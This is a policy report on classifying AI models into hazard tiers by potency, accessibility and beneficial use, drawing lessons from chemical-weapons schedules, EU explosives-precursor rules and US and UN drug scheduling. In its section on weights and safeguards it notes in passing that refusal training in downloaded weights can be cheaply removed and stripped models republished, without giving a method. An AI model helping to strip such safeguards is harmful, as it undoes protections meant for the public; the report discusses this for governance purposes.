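# Classifying AI models by dangerous capability, ease of access and beneficial use

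## What potency, accessibility and hazard tiers mean

Governments sort dangerous chemicals and drugs into classes so that a factory or pharmacy can look up its duties without anyone judging each substance afresh. The classes rest on some mix of how much harm a substance can do, how easily people can get it and what good it does. AI developers and regulators now face a similar job. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. Anyone can download some AI models, while others are available only through a service that monitors requests. A hazard tier is a class of AI models based on their potency, accessibility and beneficial use together.

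### Hazard and risk

Toxicologists distinguish hazard from risk, though in ordinary speech people often use the words interchangeably. A hazard is a thing's capacity to do harm. Risk also includes how likely the harm is, which depends on contact. *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*, from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), explains that a tiger is the same hazard wherever it lives because it can always injure people badly. The risk is low while the tiger is in a zoo enclosure and much higher for someone who meets it in the wild.

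The Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS), the United Nations' labelling system, grades hazard alone. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Purpose, scope and application of the globally harmonized system* (2025) is the chapter that sets out what the system covers. Each chemical goes into a category based on what it can do by its own nature (burn, corrode, poison, cause cancer), and the category determines the warnings on the label. The GHS defines risk as hazard × exposure and leaves exposure to national authorities, who set such things as workplace limits. A drug compound, for example, can carry hazard warnings while workers make and ship it, but the GHS requires no label when a patient takes it, because by then a drug agency has judged the risk of that dose acceptable.

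A schedule is a legal list of substances that share one set of controls on who may make, hold or sell them. It may also cover precursors, the ingredients used to make a controlled substance. Capacity for harm alone is not enough to decide these controls, so schedules also depend on use and access, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention and the US Controlled Substances Act. A hazard tier for an AI model is closer to a schedule than to a GHS category. Because the tier depends partly on access, a toxicologist would call it a risk class.

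### The three terms for a substance

Potency is how much serious harm a thing could enable if someone used it fully and without safeguards. For a poison, that is roughly how many people a given quantity could kill. (Pharmacologists use the word more narrowly, for the dose that produces a given effect.)

Accessibility is how easily a person can obtain and use that potency, given the money, skill and equipment required and the checks they must pass. A toxin that must be made in a specialist laboratory is less accessible than one sold in shops, even if both are equally deadly.

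Beneficial use is the good that something does when people use it for legitimate purposes. Chlorine has been used as a weapon, but it also makes water safe to drink, so a regulator who considered only its use as a weapon would ban something that saves a great many lives.

### Weights, services and safeguards

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model gives useful answers, so they hold what the model has learned. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

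An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and change. Many people call such models "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that developers often withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Release is also permanent, because removing the file from a website does not delete the copies people have already downloaded.

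A guarded model is one that people can reach only through a hosted service. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers, and users send requests and get answers through an app or a programming interface that lets other software use the model. The developer can filter requests, keep logs, check who users are and close accounts.

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train some into the weights, mainly by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, and build others into the service, such as filters and monitoring. A downloaded model comes without the service's safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, conclude from experiments published in 2023 that people can remove the safeguards in the weights for a few hundred dollars.

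Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model further on new data, which is called fine-tuning. Most people who do this want something harmless, such as a model that handles a neglected language or drafts medical notes. Fine-tuning produces a modified copy, as does merging the weights of several models or compressing a model to run on cheaper machines.

### The three terms for an AI model

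A model's potency is the serious harm it could enable with its safeguards off, whether the model is guarded or downloadable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) would judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-equipped group could get out of it through further training, but it allows evaluators to judge a hosted model as its provider runs it, with refusals and monitoring in place. That is reasonable for deciding whether one particular service is safe to open to users. In a ranking of both kinds of model, however, it would count the safeguards twice, once as lower potency and again as lower accessibility. It is cleaner to keep potency the same however the developer releases the model, and to put everything that stands between a person and that potency under accessibility.

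Two products can have the same potency but differ in accessibility. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with a beneficial purpose in those fields can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. The barrier to using the model's capabilities in those fields is therefore the safeguards for Fable users and the application for Mythos users.

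For a downloadable model, accessibility depends mostly on the hardware and skill needed to run it. But the average user's skill is a poor guide because, as Tse and colleagues note, a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model, which ordinary users then only have to download.

Potency also has to be judged against a baseline, because libraries, search engines and older models already give some help. Uplift is how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model than with the other means they have. An uplift study measures it by giving one group the model and another group, for example, only the internet. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and sources already allow. A model may give large uplift over a search engine and still add little marginal risk if an equally helpful model is already free to download. To place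 a new model quickly, an evaluator can compare it with a reference model, an existing model whose abilities are well known.

Beneficial use covers what the model does for its users and, separately, the benefits added by how it is released. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending patient data elsewhere, and some safety research requires direct access to the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that keeping some models closed might hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power.

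### Existing access and permitted access

Access is both an input to a classification and a result of it. The input is existing access, or how easily people can get the item now, which the classifier has to establish. The result is permitted access, or how easily the rules let people get it. Toh and Jain use access in this second sense. They rate its breadth from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone, anonymously, by download) and cap a model's rating according to its capability and safety record.

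A scheme that confuses the two is circular, because a restriction on access can become the grounds for lifting that restriction. According to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026), Anthropic at first limited its Mythos model to organisations such as the US government because it was so good at finding security flaws, then widened access in June 2026 with some safeguards in place. A regulator who scored the model during the limited phase would have rated its accessibility low, since few people could use it, and so given it a low tier. If a low tier allowed open release, the weights could then be made public. Accessibility and the tier would rise, and the rules would call for a restriction that nobody could impose any more.

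The way out is to score the access that would follow from the decision on the table. One of Toh and Jain's formulas has this form. Stripped to its core, it reads:

permitted access = the largest X for which R(X) ≤ R_max

X is a possible breadth of access, R(X) is the expected risk if access were that broad, and R_max is the most risk the regulator will tolerate. The regulator considers each level of access in turn, without favoring the current one.

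Existing access still matters as evidence, because a new release adds less risk if people can already download a similar model. If the model's own weights are already public, a ban on downloading them will do little to stop people who are willing to ignore it. If a model's low accessibility score depends on the developer's own controls, the model should be reclassified once those controls are no longer in place.

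### Why one scale cannot rank two models

The hardest case for any scheme is comparing a strong, guarded model with a weaker one that anyone can download. Mythos 5.2 is the example of a strong model here. GLM-5.3 is treated here as the weaker one because open-weight models tend to trail the leading closed models by some months. Its developer, the Chinese company Z.AI, is one of the two organisations behind the framework by Tse and colleagues. They report that vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, that wider access through a service followed, and that the full weights were released only after the safety evaluations.

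Ranking models by potency alone puts Mythos first, whether Anthropic vets every user or publishes the weights, even though publishing them would make the model much more dangerous. Ranking by access alone puts GLM-5.3 first, but tied with even very weak models that are free to download.

Safeguards can change which of two models adds more risk, as some invented figures show. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out the same kind of attack. With safeguards off, a strong model would raise each person's chance of success by ten percentage points, and a weak model would raise it by two. All 1,000 can use the weak model, so it leads to 20 extra successes. If only 10 people get past the strong model's safeguards, it leads to one extra success. If 500 get past, it leads to 50. The two models lead to the same number of extra successes if 200 people, or one in five, get past. Which model belongs in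 the higher tier therefore depends on how well the safeguards work, and a classifier can't determine that from potency or mode of release.

The sum counts every successful attack as equally bad, although a stronger model might make a worse kind of attack possible. It also leaves out beneficial use.

### Who classifies, and in what order

Release committees at the laboratories, regulators and outside evaluators all classify models this way. Toh and Jain compare the three. Developers who assign their own tiers work fast, but nobody independent checks the result. Regulators can set thresholds in law, as the European Union has, which gives the tiers authority, but this approach is slow and coarse. Toh and Jain favour independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, which would certify a tier against published tests. Who assigns the tiers matters because developers disagree about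 what is safe to release. In mid-2025 Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for open release, so one company could publish, after very little testing, a model that another would have considered too dangerous.

Whoever does the work, it falls into the same steps, most of which have some counterpart in the control of chemicals and drugs:

1. Decide what the tier applies to: the training data, the weights, a service or a modified copy.
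2. Measure what the model could help someone do with its safeguards off.
3. Measure how easily people could obtain and use that capability.
4. Weigh the beneficial use, including what the form of release adds.
5. Combine the three judgements into a tier.
6. Attach duties to the tier, and settle what would later move a model up or down.

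## How chemical controls sort substances

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since April 1997. Its members have to prevent chemical warfare without closing the factories that use some of the same substances to make plastics and dyes. Rautenbach and Kumar count 193 member states in *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects their chemical industries. Three lists of chemicals, called Schedules 1, 2 and 3, mostly determine which plants must report to the OPCW and how closely it monitors them.

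### What counts towards each schedule

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* lists criteria that member states must take into account when they decide which of three schedules a chemical belongs in. The criteria cover the chemical's history as a weapon, its toxicity, its place in the production chain and the scale of its lawful use. They have no scores or weights, and no rule sets how many a chemical must meet.

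One criterion for Schedule 1 is whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used the chemical as a weapon. Schedule 3 has nearly the same criterion, and Schedule 2 has no such criterion. A record of use in war can therefore support placing a chemical in either the strictest class or the lightest, so the choice between them must depend on other factors.

The toxicity guideline for each schedule describes a chemical with "such lethal or incapacitating toxicity as well as other properties" that *would* (Schedule 1), *could* (Schedule 2) or *might* (Schedule 3) enable its use as a weapon. The guidelines also describe the risk to the treaty's purpose as "high" for Schedule 1, "significant" for Schedule 2 and simply a "risk" for Schedule 3. They set no lethal dose or other number to separate the levels. Members can also add a chemical to Schedule 1 if it closely resembles one already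 listed there and probably has comparable properties, which lets them list a substance before anyone has used it.

The further a precursor is from a finished weapon, the further down the schedules it tends to be. A precursor used in the final single technological stage of making a Schedule 1 chemical can go into Schedule 1. Schedule 2 covers precursors used in reactions at the final stage and others important in production. Schedule 3 covers ingredients important for making Schedule 1 chemicals or Schedule 2 precursors. This ordering is the closest the guidelines come to accessibility, since someone who already has a late-stage precursor has less work left. Drug treaties also list precursors, in separate tables.

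The last criterion is lawful use. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no use for permitted purposes. Industry does not make Schedule 2 chemicals in large commercial quantities, but it may make Schedule 3 chemicals in such quantities. Quantity is only a rough measure of benefit, because some substances are very useful in tiny amounts.

### Four examples

Sarin, a nerve agent, is in part A of Schedule 1, which lists toxic chemicals. OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019), an annotated version of the lists, gives sarin as one example of a family that the schedule defines by a general formula. The formula also covers close relatives of sarin, so a chemist can't avoid the list by making a small change to the molecule.

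Thiodiglycol is in part B of Schedule 2, which covers precursors. Rautenbach and Kumar note that textile dyers use it. It is listed because of what someone could make from it, not for its own toxicity.

Phosgene is in part A of Schedule 3. Armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. Chlorine has a similar wartime record but is not on any schedule.

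Heavy industrial use explains much of why the schedules don't rank chemicals by potency. Phosgene is more toxic than thiodiglycol but is in Schedule 3, while thiodiglycol is in the stricter Schedule 2. Chlorine is not scheduled at all. Rautenbach and Kumar write that Schedule 3 chemicals face lighter trade controls than the others because they are produced commercially on a large scale.

Large-scale production also makes a chemical easier to get, but the guidelines don't take this into account. Easier access would raise a substance's hazard tier, yet the convention treats large-scale production only as a reason for lighter controls. That may be sensible for phosgene, which industry would find hard to replace. If an AI scheme copied this rule, a model could move into a less strict class as more people downloaded it, so an AI scheme has to score use and access separately.

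### Quantities and duties

A separate part of the treaty's Verification Annex sets the duties for each schedule. The table below gives the main duties, with a fourth column for organic (carbon-based) chemicals that are not on any schedule.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Other organic chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Sarin | Thiodiglycol | Phosgene | Acetone |
| Who must declare | Approved facilities, but not laboratories that make under 100 g a year | Sites that make, process or consume more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Sites that make more than 30 tonnes a year | Sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |
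| Who faces routine inspection | All declared facilities | Sites above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year | A random selection of sites above 200 tonnes a year | A random selection of sites above 200 tonnes a year |
| May members export to non-members? | No | No | Yes, with an end-use certificate | Yes |

Schedule 1 nearly bans the chemicals it lists. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Verification Annex, Part VI*, a country may hold them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. It may hold no more than one tonne of them in total at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in a year. Most production must take place at a single small facility that the government approves, though other approved sites may each make up to 10 kg a year. The sending and receiving countries' governments must both tell the OPCW about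 a shipment at least 30 days ahead, and the receiving country may not pass the chemical on.

Members can adjust a duty without moving a chemical to another class. For example, saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 toxin, has medical and diagnostic uses that need only milligrams. Since 1999, countries have been able to ship up to 5 milligrams for those uses without the usual 30 days' notice.

Schedule 2 has no ceiling on quantity, but it has declaration thresholds that differ a thousandfold. According to *Verification Annex, Part VII*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the threshold is 1 kg for BZ (an incapacitating agent), 100 kg for the other toxic chemicals on the list and 1 tonne for precursors such as thiodiglycol. Inspections begin at ten times these quantities, according to UK government guidance (2025).

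The thresholds for Schedule 3 are much higher than those for Schedule 2 and apply only to production. A plant that makes 25 tonnes of phosgene in a year has nothing to declare, while one that processes two tonnes of thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, must report what it did with the chemical. Schedule 3 inspections are also lighter, with at least 120 hours' notice from the OPCW and normally no more than 24 hours on site, compared with 48 hours' notice and up to 96 hours on site for Schedule 2.

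The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* also caps the number of inspections. Schedule 3 sites and sites making other organic chemicals share a yearly limit for each country of three inspections plus 5 per cent of the declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites can therefore expect no more than eight inspections a year. Each inspection aims in particular to confirm that nobody at the plant is making a Schedule 1 chemical without authority. Inspecting the less strictly controlled classes therefore partly serves to enforce the controls on Schedule 1, because it gives inspectors access to factories whose equipment or ingredients could be used to make more dangerous chemicals.

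Chlorine is not even in the fourth column because it is not organic. US reporting rules exclude inorganic chemicals unless they are on a schedule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)*.

### The ban behind the lists

The convention keeps its ban separate from its schedules, so the ban can cover newly invented chemicals that the schedules don't list. OPCW's treaty text counts every toxic chemical and precursor as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. A toxic chemical is any chemical, whatever its origin, that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes. Permitted purposes include industry, farming,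 medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

A tank of chlorine at a waterworks is therefore lawful, but the chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if its owner means to poison people with it, even though it is not on any list. The condition about type and quantity matters because governments can lie about their intentions. A state that held 40 tonnes of a nerve agent and called it a research stock would be in breach, and nobody would have to prove what it intended.

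The schedules add duties to that ban. They determine who must report and who gets inspected, restrict trade with non-members and, for Schedule 1, limit how much a country may hold and for what purposes. Because the ban is separate, a classification mistake matters less. A chemical placed in too light a schedule faces weaker controls but is still illegal as a weapon.

The general purpose criterion is harder to enforce than the lists. Routine inspectors visit declared sites, so discovering a new agent that nobody has to declare depends on intelligence, an accident or another member's suspicions. A member with such suspicions can request a challenge inspection of a particular site, but must state its concern and the information behind it. The criterion therefore answers the complaint about lists in law, but only partly solves the problem of detection. AI has no inspectorate comparable to the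 one for chemicals.

### The first change to the schedules

In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. Novichoks were not yet on the schedules. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement, according to TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list*. The general purpose criterion already made it illegal to use the agent as a weapon, but the Schedule 1 duties did not apply to it.

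Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed an addition to Schedule 1, and Russia made proposals of its own. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) records the dates that followed:

- 14 December 2018: the OPCW's Director-General issued an evaluation of the joint proposal.
- 29 January 2019: the evaluation of the Russian proposals followed.
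- 27 November 2019: the member states approved the changes.
- 10 December 2019: the Director-General formally notified them of the decision.
- 7 June 2020: the changes took effect, after a fixed wait of 180 days.

The process took almost 18 months from the first evaluation and about 27 months from the attack. According to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), it added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to the annex, the first amendment to the annex since the treaty began. Costanzi Research explains that listing brought the agents under the declaration and verification rules. The Wire quoted the toxicologist Alastair Hay as saying that the OPCW could now "keep tabs on these chemicals".

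Even then, members did not have to report their 2020 activities with the new chemicals until 31 March 2021, three years after Salisbury. The treaty had no explicit rule for facilities that were already working with a chemical when it was added to the list, so the OPCW's staff adapted existing rules. They decided that a declared facility in that position could continue without the usual 180-day pause if its government submitted any necessary changes to its declaration by 2 October 2020.

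Members approved this change without a vote, so open disagreement at the final meeting does not explain the delay. The pace may be tolerable for chemicals, since the ban applied throughout. But open-weight AI models trail the leading closed ones by only months, and a list of models that took two years to amend would mostly contain models people had stopped using.

### Strength as a dividing line

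The schedules mostly put a chemical in one class whatever its concentration, although dilute mixtures can be exempt from some of the reporting. But European Union law on explosives precursors sorts the same chemical into different classes by concentration. Explosives precursors are substances with ordinary uses that criminals can misuse to make home-made explosives. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) bases its controls on the level of threat, the volume of trade and whether a weaker product would still serve its lawful purpose while being much less likely to be used in a bomb.

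Hydrogen peroxide is a good example because, as the European Union recognised in an earlier regulation of 2013, the public widely uses it for legitimate purposes. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2018)209* (2019) gives two limits for it, by weight:

- Up to 12 per cent, members of the public may buy and keep it freely.
- Above 12 per cent and up to 35 per cent, they need a licence, which is available only in countries that run a licensing system.
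- Above 35 per cent, they may not have it at all.

For nitric acid, the two limits are 3 and 10 per cent. Professional users may buy the stronger products for their trade, but sellers have to ask how they intend to use them. Sellers must also report suspicious transactions at every strength, including the solutions that anyone may buy.

The reasoning behind the upper limit is more exact than the convention's use of tonnage. According to the European Union, the risk above this limit outweighs the public's negligible legitimate use, because alternatives or weaker solutions can achieve the same effect. The EU therefore weighs the risk against the benefit of the extra strength, not against every use of hydrogen peroxide. The regulation ended licences for four chlorates and perchlorates because the public has no legitimate use for them at any strength above the basic limit.

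Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos resembles the one between a 12 per cent solution and a 35 per cent one, except that the solutions differ in strength, while the models differ only in accessibility.

Because criminals can switch substances quickly, the regulation also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the concentration limits and add substances to the reporting duty without a new law. According to EU Monitor, this power initially ran for five years from July 2019. The Commission cannot use it to restrict public sale of a new substance, a heavier measure that still requires a new law.

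The 2019 regulation corrected problems with its 2013 predecessor, which had let each country choose between banning sales to the public, licensing them and simply registering them. Rules differed from country to country, and criminals still obtained precursors. According to *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, on the Norwegian website Europalov, the Commission began consulting on a further revision in March 2025, partly to fix shortcomings found in an evaluation of the current rules.

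## How drug laws sort substances

Drug laws judge medical benefit directly, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention measures lawful use by tonnage. Tonnage would be a poor guide to a drug's value, because a medicine can do a great deal of good in doses of a few micrograms. The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 (CSA) sorts drugs into five schedules by their potential for abuse, whether they have an accepted medical use, and how safe or addictive they are.

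Before the Controlled Substances Act (CSA), one federal law covered opiates and cocaine, a second covered marijuana, and a third covered stimulants, depressants and hallucinogens. The CSA brought these drugs under one law and let the Attorney General add or move a drug without a new law. Since 1973, the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a law enforcement agency in the Justice Department, has normally exercised that power.

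### Three findings and five schedules

The DEA must make three findings before it places a drug in a schedule. In *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act*, the law professor Alex Kreit (2026) sets out what each schedule requires and the maximum sentence for trafficking.

| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use | Safety or dependence | Longest sentence | Example |
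|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety, even under medical supervision | 20 years | Heroin |
| II | High | Yes, perhaps with severe restrictions | May cause severe dependence | 20 years | Fentanyl |
| III | Less than I and II | Yes | May cause moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | 10 years | Ketamine |
| IV | Low compared with III | Yes | Limited dependence compared with III | 5 years | Diazepam |
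| V | Low compared with IV | Yes | Limited dependence compared with IV | 1 year | Cough medicine with a little codeine |

Only authorised researchers may lawfully use Schedule I drugs. Patients can get drugs in the other four schedules, under controls that loosen from Schedule II to Schedule V. No schedule permits sale for recreation. Congress exempted alcohol and tobacco by name, so these two common and harmful products are unscheduled, like chlorine.

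Some penalties depend on the specific drug and its quantity, not on its schedule. Since the 1980s, Congress has set minimum sentences this way for most of the widely used illegal drugs. Trafficking 100 kg of marijuana, for example, carries at least five years in prison, and moving marijuana to another schedule would not by itself change that.

The Act has no absolute scale for abuse, so the DEA has to compare new drugs with known ones. When it put MDMA (ecstasy) in Schedule I, it cited the drug's close resemblance to substances already in Schedules I and II. According to Kreit (2013), in *Controlled Substances, Uncontrolled Law*, a federal appeals court found in 1987 that the agency had stated no standard for measuring abuse potential, but the court accepted the comparison. If a known drug is in the wrong schedule, a new drug classified by comparison with it will be too, and using reference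 models to classify AI has the same weakness.

### What the eight factors measure

The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* lists eight factors that the Attorney General must consider when making the findings. The factors don't match potency, access and benefit exactly, but most are closer to one of these than to the others. Potency here mostly means harm to the person who takes the drug.

| Factor | What it mainly measures |
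|---|---|
| 1. Actual or relative potential for abuse | Potency and existing access together |
| 2. Scientific evidence of its pharmacological effect | Potency |
| 3. The state of scientific knowledge about it | How sure anyone can be of the rest |
| 4. History and current pattern of abuse | Existing access, as shown by use |
| 5. Scope, duration and significance of abuse | Existing access, and harm already done |
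| 6. Risk to public health | Potency and existing access together |
| 7. Tendency to cause dependence | Potency |
| 8. Whether it is an immediate precursor of a controlled substance | Accessibility, since little work remains |

None of the eight factors directly measures benefit. Evidence that a drug works as a treatment can be considered under the second and third factors, but benefit is judged separately only in the finding on medical use.

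The factors also overlap. The first repeats one of the three findings, the seventh repeats most of another, and the fourth and fifth seem to add little to the first. An internal memo from the federal health department, written soon after the Act passed, called the factors vague, redundant and circular. Kreit adds that the DEA has never explained how the eight factors contribute to the three findings. In its decisions, the agency goes through the factors one by one and then covers the findings in a separate section.

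Before the DEA starts scheduling proceedings, it must request a scientific and medical evaluation from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The DEA must accept HHS's scientific and medical conclusions, and it may not control a drug if HHS recommends against it. Otherwise, the DEA chooses the schedule.

In practice, the DEA has counted access as part of potential for abuse. When it refused to reschedule marijuana in 2011, it cited the large number of regular users and the vast amount available for illicit use. It also listed as a factor how easily people can obtain or make a drug. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, large-scale production is a reason for lighter controls.

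The DEA is right to let wider access raise a drug's hazard tier, but including access in the potency score is a mistake. A fairly mild drug that millions of people take and a lethal one that few people take can then both be classed as "high", and the class doesn't show which kind of drug each one is. Similarly, a popular open-weight model could share a class with a much more capable guarded one, with no record of why.

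### Medical use as a gate

Schedule I is the only schedule for drugs with "no currently accepted medical use". If a drug has no accepted use and enough potential for abuse to need any control at all, the DEA puts it in Schedule I, however low that potential is. The DEA uses the degree of danger only to sort drugs that have an accepted use into the other schedules.

Because Schedule I is for drugs with no accepted medical use, a drug's schedule doesn't always match how harmful it is. A couple of milligrams of fentanyl can kill, but it is in Schedule II because anaesthetists rely on it. Marijuana spent more than fifty years in Schedule I with heroin, although experts who score drugs for harm put it far below heroin.

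Kreit uses an invented drug, Substance X, to show the underlying problem. The drug has a very low potential for abuse and causes little dependence, which points to Schedule V, but it has no accepted medical use, which points to Schedule I. The Act forbids placing a drug in a schedule unless it meets all three findings for that schedule, and Substance X does not do so for any schedule. Read literally, the law requires somebody to control the drug but does not allow them to place it in any schedule.

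The DEA answers that doctors may prescribe drugs in Schedules II to V, so a drug with no accepted use doesn't belong there. That is a fair reason to keep Substance X out of pharmacies, but a much weaker one for giving it the same research restrictions and maximum sentence as heroin. In 1977 a federal appeals court in Washington doubted that a drug must go in Schedule I just because it has no medical use. The DEA's chief counsel had testified that poppy straw, in Schedule II, had no such use. But the court was deciding a different question, so its remarks were not binding.

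As of 2013, the DEA appeared never to have found that a drug had no accepted use and a low potential for abuse, so it had not had to decide how to schedule one. Every drug it had classified met all three criteria for a single schedule. Kreit finds it implausible that the drugs themselves explain this pattern and attributes it to the agency's freedom to define the terms. With criteria this loose, an agency can choose a class first and then make its findings fit.

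The test of accepted medical use also treats a drug that a thousand studies have shown to be useless the same as one that nobody has studied. Both go into Schedule I, where research requires special registration, extra security and federal approval. These restrictions make it harder to gather the evidence of benefit that would justify loosening them. Between 2000 and 2009 the government approved only eleven research projects on marijuana's value as a medicine. An AI model that few outsiders may use could get stuck in the same way if its developer or a regulator demanded proof of public benefit before widening access.

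### Marijuana as the test case

The DEA did not have a definition of accepted medical use that survived in court until 1992. One court had rejected its first attempt, which required approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that licenses medicines. Another had rejected an eight-part test because three of the parts looked impossible to meet. The version that lasted has five parts, and a drug must pass all of them:

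1. Chemists know the drug's composition and can reproduce it.
2. Adequate safety studies exist.
3. Adequate, well-controlled studies prove that it works.
4. Qualified experts accept it.
5. The scientific evidence is widely available.

Marijuana can't pass the first part because the plant's chemistry varies from strain to strain. It also failed the third because no trial had met the DEA's standard. These requirements are sensible for a pill, but they ensured that a plant would fail before anyone looked at the evidence on patients.

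In August 2023 HHS replaced the five-part test with one that required widespread medical use under licensed practitioners in state-authorised programmes and credible scientific evidence to support that use. When comparing potential for abuse, it also began to give more weight to the severity of the consequences than to the number of people using the drug. On that basis HHS concluded that marijuana belonged in Schedule III. The plant was the same, but it moved two classes because HHS had redefined two phrases that Congress left undefined.

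Attorney General Merrick Garland proposed the move to Schedule III in May 2024. He issued the proposal without the DEA, which had not yet settled its own view, according to the notice. A hearing planned for January 2025 never took place. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to finish the process as fast as the law allowed.

In April, the Justice Department (2026) immediately moved FDA-approved marijuana products and those covered by a state medical marijuana licence to Schedule III. All other marijuana stayed in Schedule I pending a new hearing. The department made the immediate move without applying the criteria, relying on a clause that lets the Attorney General place a drug in whatever schedule best carries out treaty obligations, without making the usual findings. Kreit points out that this appears to conflict with the 1977 ruling, which held that the clause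 sets only the minimum control a treaty demands.

As a result, the same plant can be in either of two schedules, depending on the seller's licence. By 30 October, the DEA had begun granting federal approval to more than 900 medical dispensaries (Zimmermann, 2026, *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries*). The new class has brought its own duties, which some in the trade don't welcome. Jackson (2026) argues in *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working As Intended* that these duties make sense for a pharmaceutical drug but don't fit cannabis.

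The hearing on the rest opened on 29 June, and the DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* page has transcripts for eleven days. All the outside participants opposed the change. The hearing excluded the most important disagreement, which was over HHS's new test. A DEA lawyer told the judge that the participants could not use the hearing to challenge that test, according to Law360's *Marijuana Rescheduling Critics Assail Government's Standard*.

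In August the government filed a 50-page closing brief asking the judge, Derek Julius, to recommend Schedule III for marijuana. Hasse (2026) noted in *Marijuana Rescheduling* that the brief mentioned the DEA's own pharmacologist once, while the opponents' brief cited her 25 times.

Then the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on gaps in the written policies for scheduling drugs. The judge paused the case on 29 September to decide whether to admit the report. It made no finding about cannabis, but according to Hasse (2026), in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*, it found that the DEA had agreed with HHS in all 84 cases that reached a final decision. That record makes the DEA's absence from the 2024 proposal look even more unusual.

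According to NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026), the judge admitted the report in October but refused to reopen the hearing, which had already produced more than 2,500 pages of testimony. NORML campaigns for marijuana reform and filed the first petition to reschedule marijuana, in 1972. Both sides had filed their final briefs by 6 November, according to Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026). The judge's recommendation was still pending in early December.

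The Justice Department still has to make a final decision on that recommendation, and the losing side will very probably sue. This process can be slow, and NORML's first petition took 22 years to resolve. The courts used to defer to the DEA's reading of the Act, but the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so judges will now decide for themselves what "accepted medical use" means.

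Many of the delays were specific to marijuana politics, but the undefined criteria would have caused trouble anyway. The DEA and HHS applied the same statute to marijuana and ended up two schedules apart. If an AI scheme used a phrase such as "significant public benefit" without defining what evidence would prove it, the same dispute would likely arise over every important model.

### The 1971 convention as a grid

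The UN Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 covers drugs such as LSD, amphetamines and sedatives. It treats benefit as a matter of degree, whereas the CSA applies a yes-or-no test. The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses how likely people are to abuse a drug, how serious the resulting public health and social problem is, and how useful the drug is in medical treatment. This assessment is decisive on medical and scientific matters. The UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 member states, then votes on the schedule. The Commission may also weigh economic, social, legal and administrative considerations, and its decision needs a two-thirds majority.

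WHO's guidance for its expert committee describes each schedule by a level of risk and a level of usefulness, which makes a grid:

| Risk to public health | Very limited or no usefulness | Little to moderate usefulness | Moderate to great usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Especially serious | Schedule I (LSD) | – | – |
| Substantial | – | Schedule II (amphetamine) | Schedule III (pentobarbital) |
| Smaller but still significant | – | Schedule IV | Schedule IV (diazepam) |

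Usefulness changes the class only in the middle row, where a more useful drug goes into a lighter schedule. The committee also has to classify drugs that fall between the categories. Mephedrone, a stimulant with no recognised medical use, went into the international Schedule II in 2015. The international system could give more weight to the drug's level of risk than to its lack of benefit. The United States puts mephedrone in Schedule I because the CSA allows no other schedule for a drug without a recognised medical use.

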